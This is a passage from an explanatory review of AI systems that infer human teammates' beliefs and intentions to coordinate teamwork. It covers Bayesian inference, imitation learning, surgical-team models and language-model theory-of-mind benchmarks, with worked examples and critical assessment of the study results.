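Zhang and Williams's EPike also infers beliefs from actions, but it infers only that the person thought the action was feasible. Suppose Ana can reach room 5 by a short corridor or a long one, and she takes the long one. EPike could not infer whether she thought the short corridor was clear, because she could have taken the long one either way. A Bayesian model also uses how likely she was to make that choice under each belief. If she would take the long corridor nine times in ten when she thought the short one was blocked, and one time in ten when she thought it was clear, then seeing her take the long corridor raises the probability that she thinks the short one is blocked from 0.5 to 0.9.

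To provide this extra information, a Bayesian model needs likelihoods that somebody has to supply or estimate from data, whereas EPike needs only an order of plausibility. The Bayesian model also needs a list of candidate beliefs, so it shares TARS's weakness when the true explanation isn't on the list.

Nested beliefs are easier to express in the logical model because EPike can represent what Ana thinks Ben thinks in the same notation as what Ana thinks. In the food-truck model, the observer reasons about a student who doesn't reason about anyone. Adding another layer means putting one inference inside another. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives the example of Zoe, who wants to run into Ali at a bar. After meeting him once, she can use the bar's location to guess where he works, and choose tomorrow's bar based on that guess. Anyone predicting her choice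 has to simulate her inference about Ali. A single Bayesian network, which is a set of variables joined by probabilities, cannot represent this, so the paper uses a specialised programming language.

### Three players and two legends

Soares and colleagues used a single network for their three-player search teams and added one variable for what the whole team had agreed. Their agent, ToMCAT, tries to work out which player received the legend with the meanings of markers 1 and 2 swapped.

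The players have 15 minutes to search a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft. They score points for each victim they treat, and critically injured victims are worth more but need all three players present. Each player carries either a stretcher, a hammer for clearing rubble, or a medical kit, and can return to base to change roles. They talk by voice chat and can place as many markers as they like. In the normal legend, marker 1 means "no victim here" and marker 2 means "regular victim here". Marker 3 means a critical victim in both legends, so ToMCAT doesn't use it.

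The network has four kinds of hidden variable:

- the legend that each player received;
- the legend that the team has settled on, which may differ from a player's own;
- whether each player is aware of a nearby victim, second by second;
- which player has the swapped legend.

The evidence is the victims that appear on each player's screen and the placing of markers 1 and 2. ToMCAT assumes that a player notices every victim on screen and stays aware of it for about five seconds. The player's awareness, own legend and team legend determine how likely the player is to place each marker. These three variables have two values each, so ToMCAT learns a probability for each of the eight combinations from recorded missions.

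A simplified example with invented probabilities shows how the update works. At the start, each player has a one in three chance of having the swapped legend. Player 2 sees a victim and places marker 1. Suppose a player with the swapped legend would do this with probability 0.8, and a player with the normal legend with probability 0.2. Then

$$P(\text{player 2 has the swapped legend})=\frac{\tfrac13\times 0.8}{\tfrac13\times 0.8+\tfrac23\times 0.2}\approx 0.67$$

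If player 2 does the same thing beside another victim, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.67\times 0.8}{0.67\times 0.8+0.33\times 0.2}\approx 0.89$$

The other two players share the remaining 0.11, although neither has done anything, because only one player can have the swapped legend.

The same marker can also be evidence that player 2 has the normal legend. Suppose he places the second one 20 seconds after the victim has left the screen. ToMCAT will probably treat him as unaware of any victim, so marker 1 looks like a correct "no victim here" under the normal legend. The two likelihoods are then reversed, and the probability that he has the swapped legend falls from 0.67 back to 0.33. A player with the normal legend might also place marker 1 beside a victim because the team had agreed to use the swapped meanings. Raising the likelihood of that from 0.2 to 0.5 would make the probability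 only 0.44 after the first marker.

A full mission contains too many possible sequences of awareness to check them all, so ToMCAT uses a particle filter, which follows a sample of 5,000 possible histories, called particles. The filter gives more weight to histories that fit the latest evidence and replaces unlikely ones with copies of likelier ones. ToMCAT calculates the probabilities of the legends by formula where it can, so it has less to approximate with the sample.

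Soares and colleagues cross-validated ToMCAT on 52 missions, repeatedly training it on four fifths of them and testing it on the rest. They used only each team's first mission, because players would probably carry the marker meanings they had agreed on into the second. ToMCAT identified the player with the swapped legend with an accuracy of 0.65 ± 0.17, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

Human observers then judged 12 further missions. ToMCAT's accuracy on these was 0.41, and the observers' was 0.33, which is no better than guessing. Soares and colleagues call the two comparable, but matching people who performed at chance is a low standard. The gap between them is only one mission, and random guessing would get at least five of the 12 right more than a third of the time. The cross-validation result is stronger evidence that the method can work, though its wide margin suggests that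 accuracy depends heavily on the mission.

Many of ToMCAT's wrong answers came from teams that hardly used the markers. Players also invented their own meanings for markers. One used marker 2 for rooms with rubble to clear, and ToMCAT interpreted this as a report of "no victim here" under the swapped legend. Others placed the wrong marker and immediately replaced it. ToMCAT did not use the voice chat, where players could have explained what they meant. Soares and colleagues expect that adding speech would improve its accuracy.

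A coordinator could wait until its confidence was high before speaking. In one mission with many markers, ToMCAT had high confidence in the right answer after about 200 seconds, which left plenty of time for a correction. But when the researchers counted only more confident predictions on the 12 judged missions, the human observers became more accurate than ToMCAT, although they were confident about fewer missions.

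ToMCAT was also given the information that exactly one player had a different legend, and what the difference was, so it only had to identify that player. A real coordinator would lack this information. ToMCAT sent no messages in this study, though the DARPA programme that funded it later tested advisors with live teams.

### Using messages as evidence

Westby and Riedl (2023), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, used team members' messages to each other as evidence. They used data from 145 people in 29 teams of five, who investigated a fictional art theft by text chat. For each question about the crime, everyone received one clue that the whole team had and one that nobody else had. Members needed to pool their clues to be sure of the answer, but didn't know which clues the others already had. Each team had five minutes, and the researchers varied who could write to whom. At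 the end, each person chose a culprit from five options.

Westby and Riedl later paired each person with an artificial agent and gave it the messages the person had sent and received. The agent estimates what its person believes about the culprit, starting from that person's clues and updating with each outgoing message. It keeps a separate estimate for each teammate its person can write to, which starts with all five suspects equally likely and changes with incoming messages. A message has less effect when it supports a belief the agent already attributes to the sender. The agent then combines the estimates into its own answer, and a setting controls how much the teammates' beliefs count.

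The researchers coded each chat message by hand as a definite or tentative yes or no about a suspect, and dropped messages that were unclear or about coordination, so the agents did not have to interpret the chat. An assistant working with a live team would have to interpret the messages itself.

The people named the right culprit 66.2% of the time, and the agents 77.2% when Westby and Riedl tuned them for accuracy on the same data. The difference was greatest for people who could write to many teammates. They did worse than the others even though they had access to more clues. The agents did best in those positions. People also paid too little attention to tentative evidence that a suspect was innocent.

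Westby and Riedl used the agents to measure how well people chose what to tell each other. The measure estimates how much each message should surprise its recipient, given what the sender has heard from that person. Calculated from the first quarter of a team's messages, it explained about 8% of the variation in final performance, compared with 0% to 3% for the standard test of social perceptiveness, in which people judge mental states from photographs of eyes. Even 8% is too little for a coordinator to predict reliably which teams will need help. Another measure explained 51%, but it relied on people's final answers, so it could not have given an early warning. Successful teams also shared new information early and used later messages to settle on an answer.

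The interventions took place only in simulation. From the messages it had seen, each agent chose the one that would bring a teammate's estimated beliefs closest to those of the person it assisted. This raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.1%. Sending random messages raised it to 79.0%, so choosing messages this way added about three percentage points.

Both gains are in the agents' answers. An agent takes every message it receives into account, but the people in the experiment struggled when they had many teammates to listen to, so more messages might have made the people's answers worse. The rule for choosing messages also moves teammates towards the sender's view even when the sender is wrong.

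### Working out who is doing what

Teammates who agree on all the facts can still waste time by starting the same job. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with Bayesian Delegation, a form of inverse planning. Its artificial agents prepare simple dishes in small kitchens modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. The agents can't communicate, so each must infer what the others intend to do. Since every agent can see the whole kitchen, none needs to infer what the others know about it.

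Each agent keeps a probability for every way of allocating subtasks. If Ana and Ben had only rooms 2 and 5 left to search, there would be four allocations: Ana in 2 and Ben in 5, the reverse, both in 2, or both in 5. The agent updates their probabilities from the history of actions:

$$P(\text{allocation}\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;P(\text{allocation})\prod_{t}\prod_{i}\exp\!\big(\beta\,Q_i(s_t,a_{i,t})\big)$$

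A planner calculates $Q_i$, the value of member $i$'s action at time $t$ in state $s_t$ for the subtask the allocation gives that member. The constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the agent expects others to choose the best action. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and Ben takes a step that is worth one unit more for searching room 2 than for searching room 5. The allocations that put him in room 2 then become about 2.7 times as probable relative to those that put him in room 5. Three such steps multiply the ratio by about 20.

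Before anyone acts, the method favours allocations that the team can finish quickly and rules out subtasks that nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato before someone has chopped it. Each agent then acts on the most probable allocation. It uses only what everyone can see, even to infer its own role, so an AI coordinator that can see the whole kitchen could make the same calculation.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with every agent in a team using the same program. The table gives the average number of time steps the teams needed.

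| Program | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same starting probabilities, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Learning from the others' actions saved about two steps with two agents but nearly seven with three. When agents had to work with partners running different programs, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps, only slightly fewer than the 50.0 for the program that never updated its probabilities. Much of Bayesian Delegation's success may therefore depend on teammates who plan in the same way.

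Forty-five people watched six scenes of two agents at work and rated which subtasks each agent was probably doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their ratings more closely than any of the four alternatives did. As with the food trucks, this shows that the method interprets behaviour somewhat as people do. It doesn't show that the method can follow what people in a kitchen intend, because no people cooked with the agents. Wang and colleagues also point out that an agent cannot tell when it has finished its own part of a shared subtask. They expect larger groups to need norms or hierarchies as well.

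An agent that correctly identifies its partner's subtask can still coordinate badly if it carries on with its old plan. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, tested this with artificial partners that changed what they were doing. In an open kitchen, an existing agent, ProAgent, identified its partner's current subtask correctly 78% of the time. In 41% of those correct cases, however, it chose or continued work that duplicated its partner's or did not fit with it.

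Their own program, BayesBeliefAgent, was hardly better at identifying the subtask (79%) but reduced those poor decisions to 20%. It interrupts its work when its estimate has been stable and confident but the partner does something very unlikely under that estimate. With one group of partners, it changed plans about twice per game. A rule that reconsidered the plan whenever the partner finished a subtask or picked up a relevant item did so 169 times and scored about the same. The improvement was much smaller in kitchens where neither agent could work independently, and agents trained by reinforcement learning still scored higher in most of the kitchens.

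Both kitchen systems need people to define the possible subtasks beforehand. Some newer systems automate part of the modelling. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model for a given situation and adjusts it as needed. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model to predict what its partner would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the partner did.

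### What a person could have seen

In April 2026, Kolb and colleagues published a method that infers what a person believes only from what she could have seen. Their robot keeps two maps of a house, one with its estimates of where the objects are and one with its estimates of where the person believes they are. When the robot can see her, it uses the angle of her hips and shoulders to estimate where she is looking, and checks whether any walls block her view. If it loses sight of her, it assumes she took a direct route from where it last saw her to where it sees her next. It then updates the map of her beliefs with everything she would have passed.

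The method uses fixed rules, not probabilities. An object is either seen or unseen, and the robot adds to the person's map only what is in its own. If she has noticed something the robot hasn't, her map will be wrong.

Kolb and colleagues tested the robot in a simulated house. In the scenario, a parent leaves the house tidy, the children move most of the objects during a party, and the parent comes home and walks through the rooms with the robot following. On average, the robot's estimate of where the parent believed an object to be was off by about 0.36 metres. Giving the robot perfect information about the objects and the parent's movements did not reduce the error. Some of the error came from the simulator, which produced errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved.

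The simulated parent noticed everything in view and updated her beliefs by the same rules as the robot, but a real parent might look straight at the keys and not notice them. The trial on a physical robot was only a demonstration, and Kolb and colleagues know of no dataset that records what people in a realistic home or workplace believe about their surroundings. Without such data, researchers cannot say how often such a robot would infer a person's beliefs correctly.

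The robot can use the difference between the two maps to decide what to mention. If the parent wants to cook, it finds the objects she is wrong about and uses a language model to pick the ones that matter for cooking. When the model considered one object at a time and reasoned before answering, 77% of the objects it chose were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant ones. When it considered the whole list together, only 56% of its choices were relevant, but it found 86% of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first method because they expect people to mind unnecessary reminders more than missed ones.

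The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) is even more sparing, saying nothing about a false belief until the belief stops someone from finishing a task. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is, and the robot fetches it from the refrigerator only after he has failed to find it.

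## Learning a team's habits from recorded teamwork

Bayesian theory of mind predicts behaviour by assuming that people mostly act sensibly on what they want and believe. Real teams also have habits, including bad ones, and no expert could write them all down. Socratic, an AI coordinator developed by Sangwon Seo and Vaibhav Unhelkar at Rice University with several colleagues, learns these habits from recorded practice sessions. During a task, it infers the members' intents and interrupts when those intents don't fit together.

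Seo (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Teamwork*, argues that sensors can keep recording teamwork with little attention from experts, whereas writing rules for effective teamwork takes a lot of their time. Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, add that there would be too many rules to write, because which intents go well together depends on the situation. Even their simple box-moving game has about 40,000 situations. They also doubt that a team could simply follow the best behaviour calculated by a program, because the calculation is too slow for many practical problems and people would make mistakes in carrying out the result.

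The recordings need to include mistakes, because a coordinator trained only on good teamwork would have little basis for predicting what people do after a misunderstanding. Many methods of imitation learning, which builds a model of behaviour from examples, assume that the examples come from experts.

The group began with surgery in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Kennedy-Metz and colleagues, 2021), which used two simulated scenarios based on real teamwork in cardiac operations. Their program detected over 75% of the cases in which team members had misaligned mental models. But it relied on perfect knowledge of how the team behaved, which nobody has for a real team, and the paper did not address when the program should intervene.

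### A hidden intent behind each action

Unhelkar and Shah (2019), in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior*, introduced the Agent Markov Model, which treats a person's intent as a hidden cause of her actions. It has four parts:

- the set of intents she might have;
- the probability of each intent at the start of the task;
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action in a given situation under a given intent;
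- a transition rule, which gives the probability that she will switch to another intent after what has just happened.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current situation and intent, not on everything that came before.

In the box-moving game Movers, two workers have to carry three boxes to a truck, and each box takes both of them to lift. If Ana is one of the workers, her intent is the box or truck she is heading for. When she wants the left-hand box, she will usually step left, and the policy records how often. If she reaches the box and nobody joins her, she may give up and try another one, and the transition rule records how often she does. Neither part requires explaining why she behaves this way or assuming that it is a good idea.

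Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, gave each team member a separate model of this kind. Earlier methods for learning team behaviour left out hidden intents, assumed that all members shared the same intent, or assumed that intents never changed. None of these methods would suit a team in which Ana waits at one box while her partner waits at another.

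### Learning from partly labelled recordings

A recording shows where a team member went but not where they meant to go. Someone has to label those intentions, and labelling every moment of every session takes a lot of work. Seo and Unhelkar's algorithm, the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL), needs labels for only some of the recordings.

BTIL alternates between two calculations until the results settle. It first uses its current estimates of the policies and transition rules to calculate how probable each intent was at every unlabelled moment, given what the person did before and afterwards. It then re-estimates the policies and transition rules, weighting each unlabelled action by those probabilities.

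In a simplified example, the labelled recordings show Ana in a certain spot eight times while she wants the left-hand box. She steps left six of those times, so the estimated probability that she steps left in that situation is 0.75. In an unlabelled recording she steps left from the same spot, and BTIL calculates a probability of 0.9 that she wanted the left-hand box. It adds 0.9 to both the number of left steps and the total, and the estimate becomes 6.9/8.9, or about 0.78.

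Seo and Unhelkar tested the value of unlabelled data with simulated teams, whose true policies they knew. They gave BTIL 20 labelled recordings, then added 180 unlabelled ones. In Movers, where almost half of the recordings showed suboptimal teamwork, the average difference between the learned and true policies fell from 0.07 to 0.04. Random guessing gave a difference of 0.14. The improvement was larger in Cleanup, a game in which the two members should pick up different rubbish bags, where the difference fell from about 0.20 to 0.05 or less.

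They then recruited 33 people, who each played both games with a programmed partner. The participants marked their destination on the screen as they played, so every time step had a label. The researchers withheld some of these labels from BTIL and checked how often it got the intent wrong in recordings it had not learned from.

| Labels BTIL received | Wrong intents in Movers | Wrong intents in Cleanup |
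|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 30% |
| Half | 16% | 35% |
| One fifth | 20% | 42% |
| Random guessing | 72% | 77% |

BTIL did well in Movers with few labels, but in Cleanup it made many more mistakes, and withholding labels hurt its performance more. The labels were also unusually accurate, because the game only let participants pick up the item they had marked. In ordinary work, Ana might set off down a corridor before deciding which room to search, and asking her to name a destination might make her stick to it.

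### Following intents during the task

During a live task, the coordinator has no labels and cannot see what people will do next. TIC, the intervention system that Seo, Han and Unhelkar built on top of BTIL, therefore keeps a running probability for each member's intents and updates it after every action:

$$P_{t+1}(x')\;\propto\;\sum_{x} P_t(x)\,\pi(a\mid s,x)\,T(x'\mid x,a,s')$$

Here $P_t(x)$ is the probability that the member has intent $x$ at time $t$. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability that someone with that intent would take the observed action $a$ in situation $s$. The transition rule $T$ gives the probability that she then switches to intent $x'$ in the new situation $s'$. This step-by-step updating is called filtering.

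Suppose the coordinator thinks Ana is equally likely to want the left-hand box or the right-hand one. She steps right, which she would do with probability 0.8 if she wanted the right-hand box and 0.3 if she wanted the left-hand one. The probability that she wants the right-hand box rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If people change their minds after one step in ten, it then falls to 0.68. Another step to the right raises it to 0.85.

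The coordinator's messages also change people's intents, so TIC has to account for them. If it tells Ana to go to the left-hand box, with an assumed acceptance rate of 90%, it moves 90% of the probability to that box. The box then has a probability of about 0.91 before Ana has taken a step towards it.

In simulated teams, TIC inferred intents with over 80% accuracy in Movers and in Flood, a rescue game. Accuracy was around 60% in Cleanup and in Blackout, a rescue game for teams of three. Seo and colleagues suggest that Cleanup and Blackout had too little training data for their size.

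TIC also relies on an approximation, predicting team members' actions from the true situation, which the coordinator sees in full, even though the members see only part of it. This matters when a member has a false belief. Suppose the robot has left for another box, and Ana, who can't see this, is still waiting for it. TIC can learn that people in this situation often keep waiting, but it can't represent the reason, which is that Ana thinks the robot is coming.

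Socratic's designers accepted the same limitation to keep the system simple. They suggest that later versions could include other hidden influences on behaviour. Canady, Unhelkar and colleagues have extended the Agent Markov Model in a similar way, by allowing several hidden factors to change over time.

### Deciding when to interrupt

Once TIC has inferred the members' intents, it uses the learned model to predict how well the team will do if nobody interferes. It then finds the combination of intents that would lead to the best result. In the version that Socratic uses, the coordinator intervenes if

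$$g(x^*\mid s)-g(\hat{x}\mid s)>c+\delta$$

where $g$ is the expected return, meaning the total reward the team can expect from situation $s$ onwards. The team's most probable current intents are $\hat{x}$, and the best combination is $x^*$. The cost of an interruption is $c$, and $\delta$ is an extra margin that prevents interruptions for small gains.

In Movers, a team scores one point for every time step it has left when it finishes. Socratic's designers set the cost at one point and the margin at five, so Socratic intervenes only when the predicted gain exceeds six points. If the model predicts 80 points with the current intents and 88 with the best ones, the gain is eight and Socratic intervenes. If it predicts 85 and 88, the gain is three and Socratic does not intervene.

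The best combination of intents may have teammates work together at some points and split up at others. In Flood, a police car and a fire engine have 30 time steps to rescue seven people. Either vehicle can rescue the one person at the city hall or the two at a campsite, but they must repair a bridge together to reach the four at a shopping centre. The model predicts the consequences of each combination, so nobody has to specify in advance when the vehicles should work together. In simulated Movers games, this approach did at least as well as a hand-written rule about which intents were compatible.

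Over all four games, TIC improved simulated teams' results with relatively few messages. Teams did even better with a program that directed every member at every step, but it interrupted them constantly. The simulated members accepted every recommendation from TIC, which real people would not do.

The formula uses only the most probable intents, so Socratic treats a guess that is 51% likely the same as one that is 99% likely. But TARS weighs the probabilities of different beliefs when it estimates the risk of failure. Seo and colleagues also tried versions of TIC that stayed silent when confidence was low or that averaged over the possible intents. No version was best in every case, and they recommend using simulation to choose one for each team.

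### Training Socratic

*Socratic* reports two studies with human participants, both published in 2025. In the training study, 40 people each played four rounds of Movers and four of Flood online with a programmed robot teammate, producing 160 recordings per game.

Participants clicked on their intended destination, and the website prompted them if they went five time steps without doing so. After each round they watched a replay and could correct their answers. As in the earlier study, they could pick up boxes or rescue people only at the destination they had selected. The researchers used 30% of the intent labels for training and kept the rest for checking.

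They then tested whether the learned model acted on the intent it was given. They gave it one intent at a time, ran 1,000 simulations and counted how often it completed the intended subtask within 20 time steps. It succeeded 79% of the time in Movers and 58% in Flood. These figures measure how well the model imitates a person when given that person's intent, not how accurately Socratic infers a real person's intent.

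The averages combine very different success rates. The model succeeded in 99.6% of simulations when its intent was the truck, because people carrying a box almost always head for the truck. It succeeded in 69% to 75% when its intent was a box, since a person with empty hands could be going to any of the three boxes. In Flood, it reached the city hall and made the rescue 88% of the time, but did so at the campsite only 38% of the time. In most of its failures, it completed no subtask rather than the wrong one.

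### The randomised trial

For the second study, the researchers recruited new participants online and randomly assigned them to play with or without Socratic. They analysed data from 30 people in each group. Everyone played a practice round and three test rounds of each game, again with a robot. Neither player could see the whole scene or communicate with the other.

Socratic normally displayed an encouraging message. When it intervened, it paused the game and recommended a destination. The participant had to click a button to continue but could ignore the advice.

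| | With Socratic | Without Socratic |
|---|---|---|
| Movers, average score | 90.8 | 78.6 |
| Flood, average score (people rescued) | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Interventions in Movers | 3.9 | None |
| Interventions in Flood | 2.3 | None |

Both differences in score were statistically significant. The Movers scores already include a one-point deduction for each interruption. Without that deduction, the coached teams averaged about 55 time steps, compared with 71 for the others. Their scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 8.4 instead of 21.7, so Socratic may have helped mainly by preventing very slow rounds. In Flood, the researchers deducted nothing for interruptions because they considered a short delay worthwhile if it helps a rescue.

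Participants rated Socratic 3.81 out of 5 in Movers and 3.28 in Flood, averaged over questions about its intelligence, trustworthiness, effectiveness, timing and contribution, and whether they had followed its advice. Favourable answers outnumbered unfavourable ones on every question except timing in Flood. One participant complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves. Coached participants did better than the control group but did not rate their teams as significantly more fluent or more improved.

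The trial is good evidence that advice from this system helps people play these games, but much weaker evidence that the advice helped because the system inferred their intents. Socratic could see the whole scene, while participants could see only what was near them. When it sent a participant to a particular box, it also gave her information about a robot she couldn't see. The control group received no advice, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of inferring intent from the benefit of hints based on a view of the whole scene.

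A third group could have received a simpler message, such as the robot's location or its next destination, the same number of times during the game. If that group had scored as well as the Socratic group, the elaborate model of the participant would have added little. A fourth group could have received Socratic's recommendations at random times, to test whether Socratic was choosing the right moments.

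The result is also limited because half of every team was a robot, a program whose behaviour the researchers had specified. In a team of people, the coordinator would have to infer everyone's intents, and its advice to one person might depend on a wrong guess about another. The designers list larger teams, physical settings and changing membership as subjects for future work.

Socratic also recommends a destination instead of correcting the belief behind a poor choice. Ana might ignore advice to search room 2 if she still thought rubble was blocking the door.

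Like TARS and the kitchen programs, Socratic and its forerunners need a list of possibilities in advance, in their case possible intents. Seo acknowledges that expecting such a list is often unrealistic, and he plans a coordinator that would recommend actions when it cannot identify the best intents. He also notes that BTIL struggles with tasks that have very many possible situations or continuous measurements, and he is working on a replacement for such tasks.

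### Models of surgical teams

Operating theatres are an obvious place for such a coordinator, because poor teamwork can harm patients and few hospitals could spare a specialist to watch every operation. In *Boosting Team Modeling through Tempo-Relational Representation Learning*, De Luca, Varni and Passerini (2025) described an assistant that would follow a surgical team through cameras and microphones and advise it. They tested their model on two general teamwork datasets, neither from surgery. In 2026 the group moved on to recordings of simulated knee replacements, in which clinical staff operate on an artificial patient.

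Their newer models represent a team as a network. Each point in the network represents one person during a 15-second interval and holds information about her role, voice, movements and use of tools. Links run from whoever is speaking to everyone else present, and from each person to herself in the next interval. A neural network passes information along these links and learns to predict an outcome for the team. Unlike BTIL, these models do not estimate what anyone intends.

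De Luca, Longa and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Real-Time Modeling of Surgical Team Dynamics via Time-Expanded Interaction Graphs*, predicted whether an operation would be slow, medium or fast. They had data on 14 operations, of which two were slow, ten medium and two fast. Their model's macro-F1 was 70.1%, against 67.3% for the best alternative. (F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the categories.) The researchers tested the model only on teams it had not trained on, so for each slow operation it classified, the training data included at most one other slow operation.

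A second model, described in *From Multimodal Observation to Interpretable Suggestions* (De Luca, Longa and colleagues, 2026), predicted the quality of teamwork instead of its speed. The study used 15 operations, which three annotators had rated every six minutes for communication, coordination, cooperation, leadership and situational awareness. The model's macro-F1 averaged 74.2% across the five ratings, about seven percentage points above the best alternative.

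Both models can produce suggestions. The teamwork-quality model searches earlier recordings for a similar stretch that was rated highly, identifies the behaviour that contributed most to its prediction there, and recommends that behaviour if the current team isn't doing it. In one case, a distracted leader didn't answer a nurse's question, and the suggestion was to respond more promptly. Two annotators rated these suggestions 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 0.9 for suggestions from an existing method. The other model's suggestions are meant to make operations faster, and the researchers tested them only by checking whether they changed that model's own prediction.

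Nobody tried either model's advice in a live operation, which would require better speech processing. The recordings came from a single microphone in a noisy room where staff switched between German and English, and people had to correct the automatic transcripts by hand.

The two models can also lead to conflicting advice for a surgeon. The speed model often links a calm leadership style to delays, while the teamwork model recommends that style to an aggressive leader to improve cooperation. Even perfect predictions would not settle which advice to give, because someone has to decide how much speed matters compared with cooperation.

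Neither model provides evidence that changing the behaviour would change the outcome. De Luca, Longa and Passerini (2026), in *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics*, have begun asking annotators which moment in each six-minute clip most harmed teamwork and what the staff could have done instead. Communication failures made up 28% of the answers. The annotators gave two thirds of their answers one of the two lowest confidence ratings, and the researchers describe the answers as expert judgements about plausible alternatives, not tested causes.

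## Using language models to read teammates' intentions

Most of the systems described so far choose from predefined plans, beliefs or intents, and they make little use of speech. ToMCAT did not use its players' voice chat, and Westby and Riedl had to code every message by hand. If Ana said over the radio that she didn't like the sound of the ceiling in room 2, neither system could use the remark to work out why she was avoiding the room.

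Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read such a remark as it stands. Their training on huge amounts of text also lets them suggest explanations that no designer listed. And they can put a conclusion into words, such as "Ana thinks the ceiling may fall", which Ana can correct if it is wrong. (The explanation may not describe what actually produced the model's decision.)

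### From a conversation to a message

A typical system keeps a record of what team members have said and done. At intervals, it prompts a language model to write a note about what each member seems to know and intend. It uses the note to predict what each member will do next, then sends a message, acts or stays silent.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, built an AI teammate of this kind for a burger-making game based on *Overcooked*. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its note-writing step was

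$$b^{n}=\text{LLM}\left(H_{0:t_n},\,b^{n-1}\right)$$

Here $b^n$ is the new note, $b^{n-1}$ is the previous one, and $H_{0:t_n}$ is the history of the game so far. The agent rewrote the note every 75 time steps. Every 25 steps it used the note to revise its plan and to decide whether to send a message of fewer than ten words. The model was too slow to choose each movement, so ordinary code moved the chef around the kitchen.

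The note serves the same purpose as the belief state in a POMDP, but it contains sentences instead of probabilities. A coordinator can't calculate a risk of failure from "Ana probably thinks Ben has room 2", so it can't apply a limit like the one in TARS unless something turns the sentence into a number.

### An early experiment with people

People working with an AI also form ideas about what it knows. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that they use these ideas to decide whether to accept or question a language model's answer. Zhang and colleagues call the two-way process mutual theory of mind and studied it with their burger game in 2024.

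The researchers analysed data from 68 people. Each person played three games with an agent that wrote notes about them and three with an agent that didn't. Participants didn't know how the agents differed. The researchers also divided them into four groups by who could send messages. Participants who could send messages chose from 11 ready-made ones. The table shows the average of each person's best score with each agent.

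| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the AI | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Communication had a significant effect on the score, but the agent's theory of mind did not. Teams that could send messages in both directions scored lowest. Participants said that sending messages added to their workload, and nearly all of them sent fewer than one per game on average. Those who received messages found them hard to follow while cooking and mostly watched what the AI did instead, though some found the messages useful for avoiding jobs that the AI had already started.

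Participants felt that the agent with theory of mind understood them better, though the effect was small. Those who could send messages also found the game easier with that agent. Feeling understood is therefore poor evidence that a team is performing better.

Theory of mind had little chance to help in this game because both players could see the whole kitchen and each other's actions, which left few false beliefs to correct. Using each person's best score may also have hidden a benefit, because Socratic seemed to help mainly by preventing very slow rounds. In an earlier test with a rule-based partner, the agent averaged 136 points with theory of mind and 115.5 without it. This difference could easily be chance, since each version played ten games and scores varied widely, though Zhang and colleagues call the result conclusive.

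Later models are much better at the underlying inferences, so these scores don't reflect what language models can do now. One part of the design is still in use, however. *NestRL* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as an *Overcooked* teammate, predicted its partner's intention and then chose from ready-made skills such as chopping and delivering. When models controlled each movement directly, they often failed even at single-player subtasks.

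### Knowing what others believe and acting on it

Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict a partner, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that partner. For example, a model could correctly infer that Ana thinks Ben has searched room 2, but still send both of them to room 5. In the kitchen tests by Goel and colleagues, ProAgent was better at predicting its partner than at adapting to it.

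In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (October 2026), Yin, Guo and colleagues measured the two abilities separately in six models. In one test, five people have to fit five meetings into 16 time slots, and moving an existing appointment carries a penalty. Everyone shares a calendar at the start. Two people then learn that one of their appointments can't move, and they tell either the whole group or only one colleague.

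The model reads the whole story. In one request, it must state what each person believes about all the calendars, and in another, it must find the cheapest schedule from each person's point of view. If a person missed the news, that schedule may not actually work.

The other test takes place in a simulated house, where two members see different things as they move around. The model has to infer where each member thinks the objects are. It then coordinates the rest of the task by assigning jobs, sending messages and exploring.

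| Model | Calendar beliefs correct | Best schedule found | Household tasks completed | Completed when given correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.7% | 52.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.2% | 88.7% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0% | 68.9% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
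| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 81.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |

The gap between inferring beliefs and finding the best schedule is clearest for Claude Opus 5.5. In the stories where the researchers could compare the two abilities directly, it got all 455 sets of beliefs right but found the best schedule in only 309 cases. Qwen3.5-9B got 66 sets of beliefs right but found the best schedule in 227 cases, which shows that a model can find a good schedule without knowing everything a person believes.

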